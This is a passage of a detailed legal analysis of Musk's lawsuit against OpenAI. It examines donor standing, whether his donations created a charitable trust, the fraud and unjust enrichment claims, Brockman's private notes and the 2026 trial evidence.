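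Gonzalez Rogers distinguished *Pinkert* in three ways:

1. Pinkert sued his own fund over a side issue, its fees. Musk was suing the charity that finally received the money, for breaking the terms of the alleged trust.
2. Musk relied on a right that he had kept and used, the right to advise the funds to give to OpenAI.
3. Beeler had herself set *L.B. Research* apart from *Pinkert*, because the UCLA donor made a restricted gift and sued to enforce the restriction, while Pinkert had attached no restriction to his.

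OpenAI argued that the difference in defendants hurt Musk's case rather than helped it. Pinkert sued the organisation he had given his money to, whereas Musk was suing the one that an intermediary had passed his money to. According to OpenAI, no court had ever let a donor to a donor-advised fund or a fiscal sponsor sue the eventual recipient for breach of charitable trust.

The point about advice is the weakest of the three. Pinkert lost because nobody had interfered with his right to give advice, and nobody interfered with Musk's either. Gonzalez Rogers noted that no party could identify a time when an intermediary had failed to send Musk's money to OpenAI as he directed. Any injury he suffered came from what OpenAI did with the money afterwards.

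Beeler's distinction helps Musk only if his gifts carried restrictions. OpenAI argued that they could not have, because Musk had given up the power to attach conditions when he paid the intermediaries, and there was no evidence that the intermediaries had attached any. OpenAI added that if the gifts did create a trust, its settlors were Vanguard, Fidelity and YC.org, because they owned the money when it reached OpenAI.

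This argument about who the settlor was is OpenAI's best, and Gonzalez Rogers never fully answered it. She wrote in a footnote that Musk was the settlor because he had created the trust, which is the point in dispute. Her main answer was that the intermediaries had done what Musk advised, and that a ruling against him would "significantly reduce the enforcement of a large swath of charitable trusts". That is a serious concern, because wealthy people give a great deal through these funds and the sponsoring organisations have little reason to sue. It is a reason to want Musk to have standing, but it does not explain how he could place conditions on money he no longer owned.

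Gonzalez Rogers's conclusion is easier to defend on the constitutional question. In a separate opinion in *Pinkert*, Judge Daniel Bress observed that nobody had accused Schwab of using misrepresentations to persuade Pinkert to open his account. Musk says that OpenAI's founders misled him about what they would do with his money, which is a more concrete injury than Pinkert's complaint of high fees on an account whose terms he had accepted. Gonzalez Rogers did not rely on this difference. It helps Musk's fraud claim more than his trust claim, because a lie can harm someone who is not the settlor of a trust.

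Musk also gave OpenAI some Tesla cars. OpenAI replied that he had named four employees who should receive them, and those four did.

### Delaware law and the California statute

OpenAI is headquartered in California but incorporated in Delaware. Under the internal affairs doctrine, only the state of incorporation regulates a corporation's dealings with its directors, officers and members. OpenAI argued that the doctrine ruled out section 5142 of the California Corporations Code, which lists who may sue over a breach of charitable trust.

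Gonzalez Rogers rejected the argument in a footnote. She wrote that the doctrine does not apply when another state has a more significant relationship to the parties and the events. OpenAI had built up its charitable assets, worked, and allegedly broken its duties in California. She then found that Musk met the statute's requirements because of his "special interest and arguable quasi-contractual interest".

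Gonzalez Rogers's view that California has the closer connection is persuasive, but she did not discuss the Code's definition of "corporation", on which OpenAI relied. Section 5142 applies to a "corporation", which the Code defines as a nonprofit organised under California's own nonprofit law or brought under it by a specific provision. OpenAI said that it was neither, and that the Code's separate rules for out-of-state charities do not include section 5142. It also said that no court had ever applied the section to a corporation from another state.

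Even if section 5142 applies, it is also unclear whether Musk is on its list of who may sue. The list does not include people with a "special interest". The nearest item is a contractual interest in the charity's assets, and he had dropped his contract claims. A quasi-contract is an awkward substitute because it is an obligation that a court imposes where the parties made no actual contract. The judge had been stricter in March 2025, when she dismissed the self-dealing claim because Musk was only a former member of OpenAI. The statute may not matter if her common-law reasoning is right, but it would be a poor fallback if an appeal court rejected that reasoning.

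Musk also argued that he could sue under California's statute on charitable solicitations, which imposes duties on those who ask for donations. OpenAI argued that only the attorney general can enforce those duties, and that the statute covers appeals to the public, not requests to a charity's own members. Musk had admitted he was a member until February 2018. Gonzalez Rogers did not rule on this argument in January, and the parties were still disputing it during the trial. MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute* (2026) quotes Musk's position that the founders' requests to him fell "squarely within the scope of the statute".

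### What scholars say about donors suing

Much of the scholarship on nonprofit law was against Musk. Iris Goodwin, whom OpenAI quoted, wrote that nearly all modern American authorities deny a donor standing to enforce a restricted gift to a public charity unless the donor expressly kept a right to its return. But her article dates from 2005, seven years before the Third Restatement changed the rule. Tewari took a similar view in comments to Fortune (2025), comparing donors to parents.

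Brakman Reiser went further, arguing that even a donor whose contract lets him sue over the use of his gift has no right to police the charity's overall mission. This is a problem for Musk because the terms he claims, that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and share its technology, come close to describing the whole organisation. Enforcing them would give Musk, who donated $38 million, a say over assets that other people's money helped to build.

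On the other side, *A Charitable Catch-22*, a law-journal article about private enforcement in California, treats *L.B. Research* as the apparent start of a move towards donor standing. It points out that attorneys general have too many other duties, and too little money, to make charitable gifts a priority. Brakman Reiser shares that concern but disagrees with the article about whether donors are the right people to fill the gap in enforcement.

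Two days after the March 2025 ruling, Rose Chan Loui, a nonprofit law expert at UCLA, said in 80,000 Hours' *Emergency pod* that OpenAI plainly held charitable assets, whatever Musk had expected when he gave. She said OpenAI's duty to use them properly came from its commitments to the public, so it could be in breach even if Musk lacked standing. Somebody else would then have to act. She suggested that if the attorneys general stayed silent, a court might appoint a "special interest party" to represent the public.

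A prospective donor can avoid much of this by putting the terms in a gift agreement. The Philanthropy Roundtable's *Musk Lawsuit Raised Key Questions Impacting the Future of Philanthropy* noted that such agreements are the usual way to record a donor's intentions, and that the "founding agreement" Musk alleged would be rare. In *Elon Musk lost his case against OpenAI*, written after the verdict, Andhov and Murray saw the case as evidence of how difficult it is to rely on private individuals to enforce the rules that govern nonprofits.

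### What the attorneys general did

California and Delaware both had the power to challenge OpenAI's plans, but neither took up Musk's case. He applied to become a relator, a private person whom the attorney general permits to sue in the attorney general's name. His application failed, according to OpenAI's motion.

The two offices dealt with OpenAI directly instead. In December 2024 Delaware's attorney general filed a brief in the lawsuit saying her office would examine any restructuring to make sure it protected the public, according to The Obsolete Newsletter, which said California was reportedly reviewing the plan too. Michael Dorff told the newsletter that an attorney general's standing in such a case is routine, but that it was unusual that one "might actually do something about it". Copernical reports that regulators in both states signed off on the restructuring before OpenAI completed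 it in October 2025.

OpenAI later used this supervision to its advantage. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026) reported that, three weeks before the trial, OpenAI asked both attorneys general to investigate Musk for "improper and anti-competitive behavior". In closing arguments, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy told the jury that the nonprofit operated under the oversight of "not 1 but 2 state attorneys general", according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

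The two states' approval of OpenAI's new structure counts against Musk in one respect, because the usual argument for letting donors sue is that nobody else is overseeing the charity. But under *Holt*, an attorney general's view that a change serves the public does not settle whether a charity has kept to the purposes for which it received its money. If Musk's gifts carried the terms he claims, the states' approval would not have released OpenAI from them.

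Traynor also wrote in *Holt* that private suits would not usurp the attorney general's role, because the attorney general would be "a necessary party to such litigation" and would speak for the public. No attorney general was a party to Musk's trust claim when Gonzalez Rogers sent it to trial, and she did not discuss whether one had to be.

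## Whether Musk's donations created a charitable trust

Musk's right to sue over a charitable trust mattered only if a trust existed. California law requires property, a charitable purpose and an intention to create a trust. Gonzalez Rogers took these requirements from *City of Palm Springs v. Living Desert Reserve*, a 1999 California appeal decision.

OpenAI disputed the third element, arguing that Musk had supported OpenAI generally and had never given money for a specific purpose. It did not deny that developing AI for the public good is charitable. The judge addressed this argument under the heading "Trust Purpose", but it applies equally to the first element, because a donor who simply gives money to a charity has not shown an intention to create a trust.

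Musk said he had contributed his time, expertise, reputation and contacts as well as cash. OpenAI also made the smaller argument that a trust must hold property, and that knowledge, skill and labour do not count. Gonzalez Rogers did not address this argument, but it looks right, and it leaves the trust claim based mainly on the $38 million Musk donated. That was less than a third of the roughly $133.2 million in donations OpenAI received between 2016 and 2020.

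### General gifts and specific gifts

The Third Restatement, which the judge had already used to decide that Musk could sue, distinguishes two kinds of gift in a comment to section 28. An outright gift to a charitable institution for its general purposes is charitable but creates no trust, while a gift for a specific purpose, "such as to support medical research", does create one. A hospital can spend a general gift on nurses or a new roof, but it must spend a gift for medical research on that research.

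Even a general gift comes with some limits. OpenAI cited *Derblom v. Archdiocese of Hartford*, a 2023 Connecticut decision, for the rule that a charity must use every gift within the purposes in its charter. It also cited *Pacific Home v. Los Angeles County*, in which the California Supreme Court said in 1953 that all the assets of a purely charitable corporation "must be deemed to be impressed with a charitable trust". That wording was awkward for OpenAI, which said that a general gift did not create a trust. In practice, a general gift and a trust differ in who can enforce the limits. An attorney general can hold a charity to its stated purposes whatever its donors intended, but a donor who relies on the Third Restatement must have created a trust himself.

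The January ruling had treated medical research of any kind as specific enough, but at the trial the judge gave jurors a narrower example than the Restatement's. According to Local News Matters' *In the hands of humans*, she told them that a gift to a hospital for "medical research on a particular disease" would be specific, while a gift to the hospital generally would not.

The rule was the same both times, and jurors could still have decided that a broader purpose was specific. But they were likely to compare Musk's gifts with the only example they had, and the new one was harder for him to match. For an AI laboratory, the equivalent of research on one disease might be a single project, such as a study of how to keep AI systems under human control, whereas Musk's alleged terms covered everything OpenAI did.

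### The two alleged conditions

Musk said he donated on the terms that OpenAI would be open source and would remain a nonprofit. The *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* cites only his deposition when it sets out these terms. Elsewhere in the order, Gonzalez Rogers quoted founding documents and messages that fit his account. The founders agreed that OpenAI would not be "organized for the private gain of any person", and that the foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". These passages describe OpenAI's purpose but don't mention Musk's donations.

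Musk's ultimatum of September 2017 tied money to OpenAI's nonprofit status, but it could only cover later payments, because a donor can't add terms to money he has already given. By the judge's figures, Musk paid just under $10 million in rent after he left the board in February 2018. He testified that he had agreed to keep funding OpenAI once he understood that its "fundamental mission of being a nonprofit open-source company continued". The case for a condition is strongest for these rent payments, which made up about a quarter of his donations, but the judge did not consider them separately.

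OpenAI answered that nobody had ever recorded a restriction. It reported no restricted donations in its tax filings or audited accounts, and Musk, who had access to them, never objected. The tax filings are weaker evidence than they seem, because the official instructions OpenAI cited define a donor's restriction as one "more specific than" the broad limits in a charity's articles. A promise to stay a nonprofit would only have repeated OpenAI's articles, so OpenAI would have had no reason to report it even if Musk had insisted on it.

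OpenAI also responded that Musk's terms merely restated commitments it had made to the general public. It matched paragraphs of his complaint to its certificate of incorporation and its charter, and quoted a letter in which his lawyers relied on "specific public objectives" in OpenAI's founding documents.

The certificate does not exactly match Musk's term, because it promised open source only "when applicable". If his term carried the same qualification, keeping a model closed might not break it. If his term was stricter, he couldn't prove it with the certificate and had to depend largely on his own word. In April 2020, five months before Musk's last payment, OpenAI removed "open source" from the certificate and promised instead to seek to "distribute" its technology for the public benefit.

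### Whether a condition can repeat the charity's mission

Gonzalez Rogers held that Musk's terms could create a trust even if they matched OpenAI's mission. She wrote that case law did not support requiring a donor to add something to the mission. She pointed out that medical research is "intertwined in the fabric" of a research hospital, yet a gift to support it creates a trust. She thought the same was true of a condition that a nonprofit and open-source organisation "remain that way".

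The hospital example does not fully support her conclusion. A research hospital also treats patients and trains doctors, so a gift for research serves only part of its mission and cannot be spent on the rest. A condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit is as broad as OpenAI's mission. It would control what kind of organisation OpenAI was, but OpenAI could still spend the money on any of its existing purposes.

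She also relied on the Restatement because it "permits broad charitable purposes". It does, but the comments she cited address whether a purpose is charitable, not whether a gift to a charity creates a trust. For a gift to create a trust, the Restatement calls for a specific purpose. A gift to support everything a university does, for example, has a plainly charitable purpose but is the standard case of a gift that creates no trust. She also did not mention *Derblom*, which gave OpenAI's argument some support, though it came from another state.

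Her conclusion may still be right. Suppose a donor writes to a charity saying he will give only if it promises to use his money as a nonprofit for good, and the charity agrees in writing. It would be strange for a court to ignore that agreement just because the charity's certificate already contained the same promise. Charities can amend their certificates, as OpenAI did, and a donor might want protection against that.

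But if a condition can match the charity's mission, we can't tell from its content whether a gift created a trust. Most donors like a charity's mission and would be upset if the charity abandoned it. If that were enough, nearly every donation would create a trust, and the Restatement's rule about general gifts would rarely apply. The donor must therefore have intended to impose a duty on the charity, not just to support what it already planned to do, and must have made that clear when he gave.

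Gonzalez Rogers did not spell out this test, though she came close when she found a genuine dispute about "whether Musk attached those terms". His sworn testimony and the surrounding emails were probably enough to create that dispute at summary judgment, but at trial he would need the jury to believe him.

Musk also argued that the rule about general gifts applied only to donors from the public, not to a charity's founders. The judge called this "novel, and unsupported" and did not rule on it. The idea has some merit, because a founder helps write the mission, so the mission is better evidence of his intent than of a later donor's. But it still wouldn't show that he meant to make his own gifts conditional.

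### The evidence at trial

Gonzalez Rogers first limited what jurors could hear about the trust. *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) allowed OpenAI's witnesses to mention their negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, but not the outcome, because jurors might have taken it as proof that OpenAI had done nothing wrong. Nobody from either office would testify, so Musk could not have questioned anyone about the decisions.

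She also let Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, testify for Musk about the power and risks of AI and the incentives to pursue it anyway. She thought this could help jurors decide whether OpenAI had broken its commitments by pursuing profit. She excluded his opinion that the risks could become catastrophic, which drew on other people's estimates of the chance of human extinction.

Atkins (2026), in *Musk Testifies Altman 'Looting' OpenAI Charity For Own Gain*, reports that Musk testified he had given the $38 million on condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit. Courthouse News reported that he also testified that Altman had assured him, in conversation and in writing, that OpenAI was committed to being open source and a charity. Even if Altman did say this, assuring Musk about OpenAI's plans is not quite the same as agreeing to the terms of a gift.

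In closing arguments, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo described the purpose differently, telling jurors that the money was for developing safe AI to benefit humanity, without enriching any individual, Local News Matters reported. Safety had not been one of the two terms in the January order. Molo said that the certificate and OpenAI's website had created the trust. The January ruling allowed this argument because it said a condition could match the mission. But the argument also gave jurors a reason to conclude that Musk had only supported OpenAI's general purposes, and the judge had told them that such support would not create a trust.

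OpenAI's lawyers asked every witness to describe specific restrictions on Musk's donations, and none did. The witnesses included Musk's financial adviser Jared Birchall, his chief of staff Sam Teller, and Shivon Zilis. The blogger Manton Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch's report of this, called it "really the whole case". This overstates it a little, because Musk could have discussed terms with Altman alone. But these three were on Musk's side and he might have been expected to tell them, and a trust requires the donor to have made his intention known.

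In her closing argument, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy mocked the idea that Musk's gifts came with permanent "strings". Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026) reported that she argued no testimony or document showed any restriction. According to Local News Matters, she also said Musk had made up his claim that a for-profit arm was acceptable only as a "small adjunct" to the nonprofit. She showed jurors exhibits in which he had not objected to raising as much as $10 billion.

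The dispute about the "small adjunct" exposed a serious problem for Musk. Once he accepted that OpenAI could have some kind of for-profit arm, his condition depended on how large that arm could grow and how much control the nonprofit had to keep, and he had no document that set either limit.

KTVU reported that Eddy argued any trust had ended in September 2020, when Musk stopped contributing. This was a weaker argument, because a trust does not normally end when the donor stops adding money to it. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports a better defence argument, that OpenAI had spent Musk's donations years before he sued. Money spent on rent left nothing for a trust to hold, but Musk could argue that the technology resulting from research had replaced the money spent on it.

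### Whether OpenAI broke the terms

If there was a trust, Musk also had to show that OpenAI had breached it. He relied mainly on OpenAI's 2023 deal with Microsoft, which gave Microsoft valuable rights to OpenAI's technology and a larger share of its profits. Molo also pointed to Brockman, whose stake in the for-profit company was worth about $30 billion at the time of the trial. Brockman had invested nothing in the company and had never donated the $100,000 he had promised the nonprofit.

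David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and, according to Piedmont Exedra, Musk's expert on nonprofit governance, testified that OpenAI's practices did not fit the customs of nonprofits. Daniel Hemel, a tax lawyer testifying for OpenAI, said that 92 of the 100 largest American charities had for-profit subsidiaries, Local News Matters reported. Hemel's figure makes it hard to argue that merely creating a subsidiary was a breach, but it is much less relevant to moving a charity's technology and staff into one, as OpenAI did with OpenAI LP.

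OpenAI's main reply was that the nonprofit had become one of the best-funded charities in the world. The OpenAI Foundation's stake in the business was worth roughly $200 billion. That figure is plausible, since PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* valued OpenAI at $852 billion, and the 26 percent the foundation received in October 2025 would be worth about $220 billion at that price.

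Molo answered that someone who steals $1 million from a bank can't defend himself by saying he left $100 million behind. He added that the foundation had hired employees only a month before the trial and mainly made grants instead of doing AI research. His comparison assumes the rest of the value belonged to the charity. OpenAI and Microsoft could reply that most of it would never have existed without outside investment.

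How much the $200 billion matters depends on the trust's purpose. If Musk gave money so that AI would benefit humanity, the foundation's wealth is evidence that OpenAI served that purpose, although the foundation still has to spend the money well. If he gave on condition that the technology be open source and that nobody profit privately, the foundation's wealth is no defense, because under *Holt* putting the assets to an equally good use does not excuse diverting them from the trust's purpose. The figure was more useful to OpenAI in persuading jurors that nobody had "stolen" a charity, and it would have mattered again if the judge had needed to choose a remedy.

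### A question nobody has decided

No judge or jury has decided whether Musk's donations created a charitable trust. In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers ruled only that the question needed a trial. The jurors then found that Musk had sued too late, so they did not decide the underlying allegations, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The judge accepted their finding.

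MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026) described the verdict as a finding that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman "did not breach Elon Musk's charitable trust". That wording implies that a trust existed and that the jury cleared them of breaching it. But according to the same notice, jurors answered only two of the eight questions on the form, because the lateness of the suit made the rest unnecessary.

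## The fraud and unjust enrichment claims against OpenAI

Musk did not have to show that a trust existed to prove fraud, because a donor can sue over the lie that led him to give. Brunson, a legal expert, told Fortune (2026) that such a claim is the way around the usual bar on donors' suits. Mekelburg and Burnson reported that Musk dropped both fraud claims before the trial, leaving two claims against OpenAI, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment.

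### How a promise can be a fraud

A plaintiff who alleges fraud in California must prove five things:

1. The defendant misrepresented something, by a false statement or by concealing or failing to disclose the truth.
2. The defendant knew that the representation was false.
3. The defendant meant the plaintiff to rely on it.
4. The plaintiff did rely on it, and was justified in doing so.
5. The plaintiff suffered a loss as a result.

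Promissory fraud is making a promise with no intention of keeping it. In *Lazar v. Superior Court* (1996), the California Supreme Court reasoned that anyone who makes a promise implies that he intends to keep it. If he does not, he has misrepresented a present fact, his own state of mind, even though the promise itself concerns the future.

A broken promise is therefore not enough to prove promissory fraud. If Altman meant to keep OpenAI a nonprofit in September 2017 and changed his mind a year later, he did not commit fraud, though he might still have helped to breach a trust.

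### The assurances

The assurances followed a failed negotiation over a for-profit company. According to OpenAI's timeline (2024), Musk agreed in the summer of 2017 that a for-profit was the next step, then demanded majority ownership, absolute control and to be chief executive. In September he created a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. The others rejected his terms.

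On 20 September Musk emailed his co-founders that this was "the final straw". He told them they could either "go do something on your own" or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit. He said he would stop funding it until they made "a firm commitment to stay", because otherwise he was a fool paying for their startup. Altman replied the next day, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

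Brockman's assurance was less direct, and accounts differ on who wrote the email containing it. According to the email, Brockman wanted to keep the nonprofit structure, and Altman was "great with keeping non-profit". In the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, Gonzalez Rogers wrote that Brockman gave the assurance in an email to Shivon Zilis, whom she described as an OpenAI board member and an employee of Musk. But OpenAI called it a second-hand report "filtered through" Zilis, and Bloomberg Law also described an email from Zilis to Musk. According to OpenAI, Zilis was Musk's liaison at the time and joined the board only after Musk left. If Zilis wrote the email, a jury would have had to decide how accurately she had reported the two men's views.

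The later statements were more guarded. In November 2017 Brockman and Sutskever showed Musk ways to raise more donations. In January 2018 Brockman was still telling him that OpenAI would "try [its] best to remain a non-profit".

OpenAI argued that the statements could not be fraud because they were only "expressions of present feeling". It cited *Clay v. Koch*, a 1996 decision in which a federal judge found that a defendant's statement that he was "committed" to a company was too vague to support a fraud claim. The judge in Musk's case replied that the assurances concerned a potential fact, "the existence and maintenance of the non-profit structure". She did not discuss *Clay* or explain how firm a promise must be to support a fraud claim.

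Her conclusion is still reasonable. Musk had just threatened to withdraw his money unless OpenAI stayed a nonprofit, and someone in his position could read Altman's reply as an answer to that threat. A statement of feeling can be false, but it would have been hard to prove that Altman was not "enthusiastic" on 21 September, and Musk had asked for something firmer than enthusiasm.

### What Brockman wrote privately

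The best evidence of intent came from Brockman's personal files, which Musk's side calls a diary. In September 2017 he wrote that this was "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He added that accepting Musk's terms would destroy "our ability to choose" and "the economics".

This entry hurts Brockman's image but is weak proof of a false promise. For most of that month, the terms under discussion were Musk's demands for control of a for-profit, and Brockman was probably weighing those. If so, the entry shows that he wanted to be rich and free of Musk, but not that he had already decided to abandon the nonprofit when Zilis passed on his assurance.

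The 6 November entry is more serious. After talking to Sutskever, Brockman wrote that the "conclusion is we truly want the b-corp" and, of Musk, that "the true answer is that we want him out". He wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, and predicted that Musk would "correctly" say they had not been honest with him about still wanting a for-profit without him. After meeting Musk, he wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him" and "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert it without him. Days later, under the heading "our plan", he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions" and that maybe they should "flip to a for profit".

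Gonzalez Rogers shortened one passage in a way that made it look worse. She wrote that Brockman could not say he was committed to the nonprofit "because that representation would be 'a lie'". Brockman's sentence was conditional: "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He was describing how a commitment would look if they soon went back on it. OpenAI announced its first for-profit subsidiary 16 months later, though the founders had already been working on the idea for some time.

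Fortune placed the "cannot say" line after a 6 November meeting at which Brockman and Altman had assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. In the longer extract that OpenAI published in January 2026, the line comes before Brockman's account of Musk's reaction and leads into a draft of what to tell him. Brockman therefore seems to have written the line while preparing for the meeting, not as a confession afterwards.

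OpenAI said "committed" referred to terms Musk had proposed. By its account, Zilis told Brockman and Sutskever in early October that Musk wanted them to commit to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats, agreeing not to quit for a time and signing a non-solicitation agreement. They never accepted. OpenAI said Brockman declined because he worried that it would be deceptive to accept the terms and create a for-profit later. The same entry ranks three options: a B-corp with suitable control, a nonprofit "w/ lots of funding", and leaving to start something else. Someone with a settled plan to convert OpenAI would have had little reason to rank a well-funded nonprofit second.

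That account fits the September email, in which Musk also asked for a commitment "to stay". But the published extracts don't mention the board seats or the other terms, so readers must take OpenAI's word for the connection. OpenAI also said that the preference for a B-corp "was not a secret" and that Musk knew about it. That is hard to reconcile with Brockman's prediction that Musk would rightly accuse them of dishonesty about this preference.

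Musk's strongest argument from the November notes would have been concealment. Brockman recorded that he and Sutskever told Musk they "wanted to get more results in the non-profit and to fundraise there". This may have been true, since OpenAI says they spent the next few months raising money. But if they didn't tell him they still hoped for a for-profit without him, they may have misled him without saying anything false. Gonzalez Rogers listed concealment in her definition of fraud but analysed the case as one of false statements.

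The notes are also much stronger evidence against Brockman than against Altman. Brockman recorded Altman saying on 6 November that his own views were "weakly held" and that if the other two would be unhappy with the nonprofit, they should "figure out the b-corp". This suggests that Altman was willing to go either way, which is consistent with him meaning what he wrote in September. Fraud requires that the person who made a statement knew it was false, but the judge did not consider the two men separately, possibly because OpenAI had asked for judgment on behalf of all its defendants together.

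Musk needed only one reasonable reading of the notes in his favour to survive summary judgment. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows AI lawsuits, wrote three days after the ruling that some readings were "perhaps innocuous".

The notes remained central at the trial, after the fraud claims were no longer part of the case. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo questioned Brockman about the $1 billion entry and asked why he had not given most of his stake to the nonprofit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). The next day, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy gave Brockman a chance to explain the entries more favorably, including the one about stealing the nonprofit, TechCentral.ie reported.

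### Most of the money came before the assurances

OpenAI also objected that Musk had given most of his money before anyone reassured him. By the judge's figures, Musk gave $38 million in total, nearly three-quarters of it before he resigned in February 2018. The rest, just under $10 million, was rent he paid afterward.

The resignation is not quite the right dividing line, because the first assurances came five months earlier. Musk's *Second Amended Complaint* lists each payment by date. The total is higher than the judge's, but the list shows how little he paid after the ultimatum:

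| Period | Musk's listed payments | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| May 2016 to 20 September 2017 | $34.1 million | 77% |
| 21 September 2017 to 20 February 2018 | $1.5 million | 3% |
| March 2018 to September 2020 | $9.0 million | 20% |
| Total | $44.6 million | 100% |

Musk could therefore have given at most about $10.5 million because of the assurances. The payments in the last period were all $290,000, made monthly for 31 months, which fits the judge's description of them as rent.

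Gonzalez Rogers answered that the timing of the statements "relates to Musk's damages or the limitations period, not actionability". She was right, because a lie that obtains only the last quarter of someone's donations is still a fraud. But her answer also means the claim was worth much less unless Musk could show that the promises of 2015 and 2016 were false as well. He alleged a scheme going back that far, but the private writings she cited all date from 2017, and OpenAI says the founders realised only early that year that they would need billions of dollars. That would explain a later change of plan without any deceit at the beginning.

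Musk also said he gave his time, reputation and connections, and a jury might have put a value on those. But most of the recruiting he took credit for happened in OpenAI's early days, so the same timing problem would have applied.

### Whether Musk believed the assurances

A plaintiff must show that he relied on the false statement and that his reliance was reasonable. OpenAI argued that Musk's testimony ruled out reliance. He said at his deposition that he had "started to suspect that he was being swindled" in 2017, that he felt he was "being tricked", and that he had begun to think the others' "real goal" was a closed-source company making as much profit as possible. OpenAI cited *Major v. Ocean Spray Cranberries*, a 2015 federal decision, for the rule that a plaintiff who never believed a statement cannot have relied on it.

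Gonzalez Rogers distinguished suspicion from knowledge, finding that Musk's testimony did not "conclusively establish" that he knew he could not trust Altman and Brockman. There was evidence that they had repeatedly reassured him after he voiced his doubts. He testified that he agreed to keep funding OpenAI once he "understood what the forward structure was", and he kept paying until 14 September 2020. She also relied on a California Supreme Court rule that whether reliance was reasonable is a question of fact except in the "rare case" where the undisputed facts allow only one answer.

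This was a good reason to leave the question for trial. People often let others talk them out of their suspicions, and someone convinced he had been defrauded would not normally keep paying the rent of those who defrauded him for three more years. OpenAI used the same testimony to argue that Musk had sued too late.

But the payments also support OpenAI's side. Musk stopped his $5 million quarterly gifts in August 2017, a month before the ultimatum, and never restarted them. If he had taken Altman's reply as the firm commitment he had demanded, we might expect him to have resumed them. He kept paying only the rent, and his own list shows a payment nine days after he threatened to cut OpenAI off, so he may have kept paying it for reasons unrelated to what anyone had told him. The judge mentioned that the quarterly gifts had stopped but did not consider what that implied.

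OpenAI also says that in mid-January 2018 Musk agreed to a plan to raise $10 billion by selling a digital currency, and that he turned against it later that month. The plan would have involved a for-profit subsidiary. If so, he was not relying on a promise that OpenAI would have no for-profit arm, though he might still have relied on a narrower promise that the nonprofit would remain in charge.

His testimony at trial would have been mixed evidence on this point. He told jurors that in 2017 he thought his co-founders "really wanted" a for-profit in which they owned as much as possible, Bloomberg reported. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026) says he acknowledged that he had no contract setting the terms of his donation and that he gave based on OpenAI's mission and his review of its charter. "If you make a nonprofit, it's a nonprofit," he said.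 He later told his own lawyer that OpenAI had "reassured" him. The charter may explain his first gifts, but a fraud claim about later gifts could rest only on that reassurance.

### Constructive fraud

To prove constructive fraud, a plaintiff must show a fiduciary or confidential relationship, an act or concealment that breached the duty it created, reliance, and a loss. The plaintiff does not have to show an intent to deceive, so the claim could have helped Musk if a jury thought that Altman and Brockman had kept things from him without intending to cheat him.

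The constructive fraud claim needed a source for the duty. In May 2025 Gonzalez Rogers allowed it to proceed on the basis of "a contract or charitable trust". By January Musk had given up the contract, leaving only the trust. OpenAI mainly argued that the trust claim failed and that constructive fraud must fail with it. The judge agreed that the two claims were linked, but she had just sent the trust claim to trial, so she sent this one too, in a single paragraph. OpenAI had added in a footnote that Musk had not relied on anything and had sued too late. She did not address those points under constructive fraud, but in the next part of the order, on fraud, she found that both raised disputed facts.

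The judge assumed that if OpenAI held Musk's money on trust, it owed a fiduciary duty "to Musk". That is questionable, because a trustee normally owes its duties to the beneficiaries, and a charitable trust exists to benefit the public. A donor's right to enforce a trust does not mean that the trustee owes him loyalty. Musk had separately pleaded that California's statute on charitable solicitations created a duty to donors, but the judge did not rule on whether it applied. OpenAI denied that any fiduciary relationship existed, though it mostly attacked the trust and Musk's right to enforce it.

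### Unjust enrichment instead of a contract

Unjust enrichment requires that the defendant received a benefit and unjustly kept it at the plaintiff's expense. Federal courts applying California law usually treat it as a quasi-contract claim. A court imposes a quasi-contract only where no actual contract covers the matter, so a plaintiff cannot ultimately recover on both a quasi-contract and an implied contract, which is an actual agreement between the parties.

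In May 2025 the judge told Musk to choose either "a quasi-contract or unjust enrichment claim", which was confusing because his complaint used both terms for the same count. A later order clarified that the choice was between unjust enrichment and implied contract. On 9 October 2025 he chose unjust enrichment. Eight days later OpenAI moved for summary judgment and mocked him for having "jettisoned his lead contract claim".

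Neither the order nor OpenAI's account of it explains why Musk made this choice, but there are plausible reasons. He no longer had to prove that he and OpenAI had agreed on definite terms, which would have been difficult with a handful of emails. Unjust enrichment also focuses on what the defendants gained, and OpenAI had become worth far more than he had donated. But he gave up the claim at the centre of his first lawsuit.

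OpenAI argued that Musk could not bring the new claim alongside fraud. It relied on *McBride v. Boughton*, a 2004 California appellate decision, for the rule that a plaintiff may seek restitution in quasi-contract if he chooses "not to sue in tort". A tort is a civil wrong other than a breach of contract, such as fraud. OpenAI said Musk had already chosen to sue in tort over the same conduct.

Gonzalez Rogers disagreed that the two claims concerned the same conduct. The fraud claim concerned what Altman and Brockman had told Musk, while the quasi-contract claim rested on "an implied agreement" whose terms OpenAI had failed to follow. Musk's lawyers had confirmed at the hearing that the quasi-contract claim did not depend on fraud.

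Her distinction relies on an implied agreement that one side failed to follow, which sounds very much like the implied contract claim Musk had dropped three months earlier. OpenAI had warned in its motion that by dropping that claim he had given up his "allegations that a contract existed between the parties", and had reserved the right to object if he brought them back. The judge did not explain how the implied agreement differed from a contract. She may have had in mind a coherent theory that she did not state, in which the parties' understanding was too loose to enforce as a contract but clear enough to make it unfair for OpenAI to keep the money.

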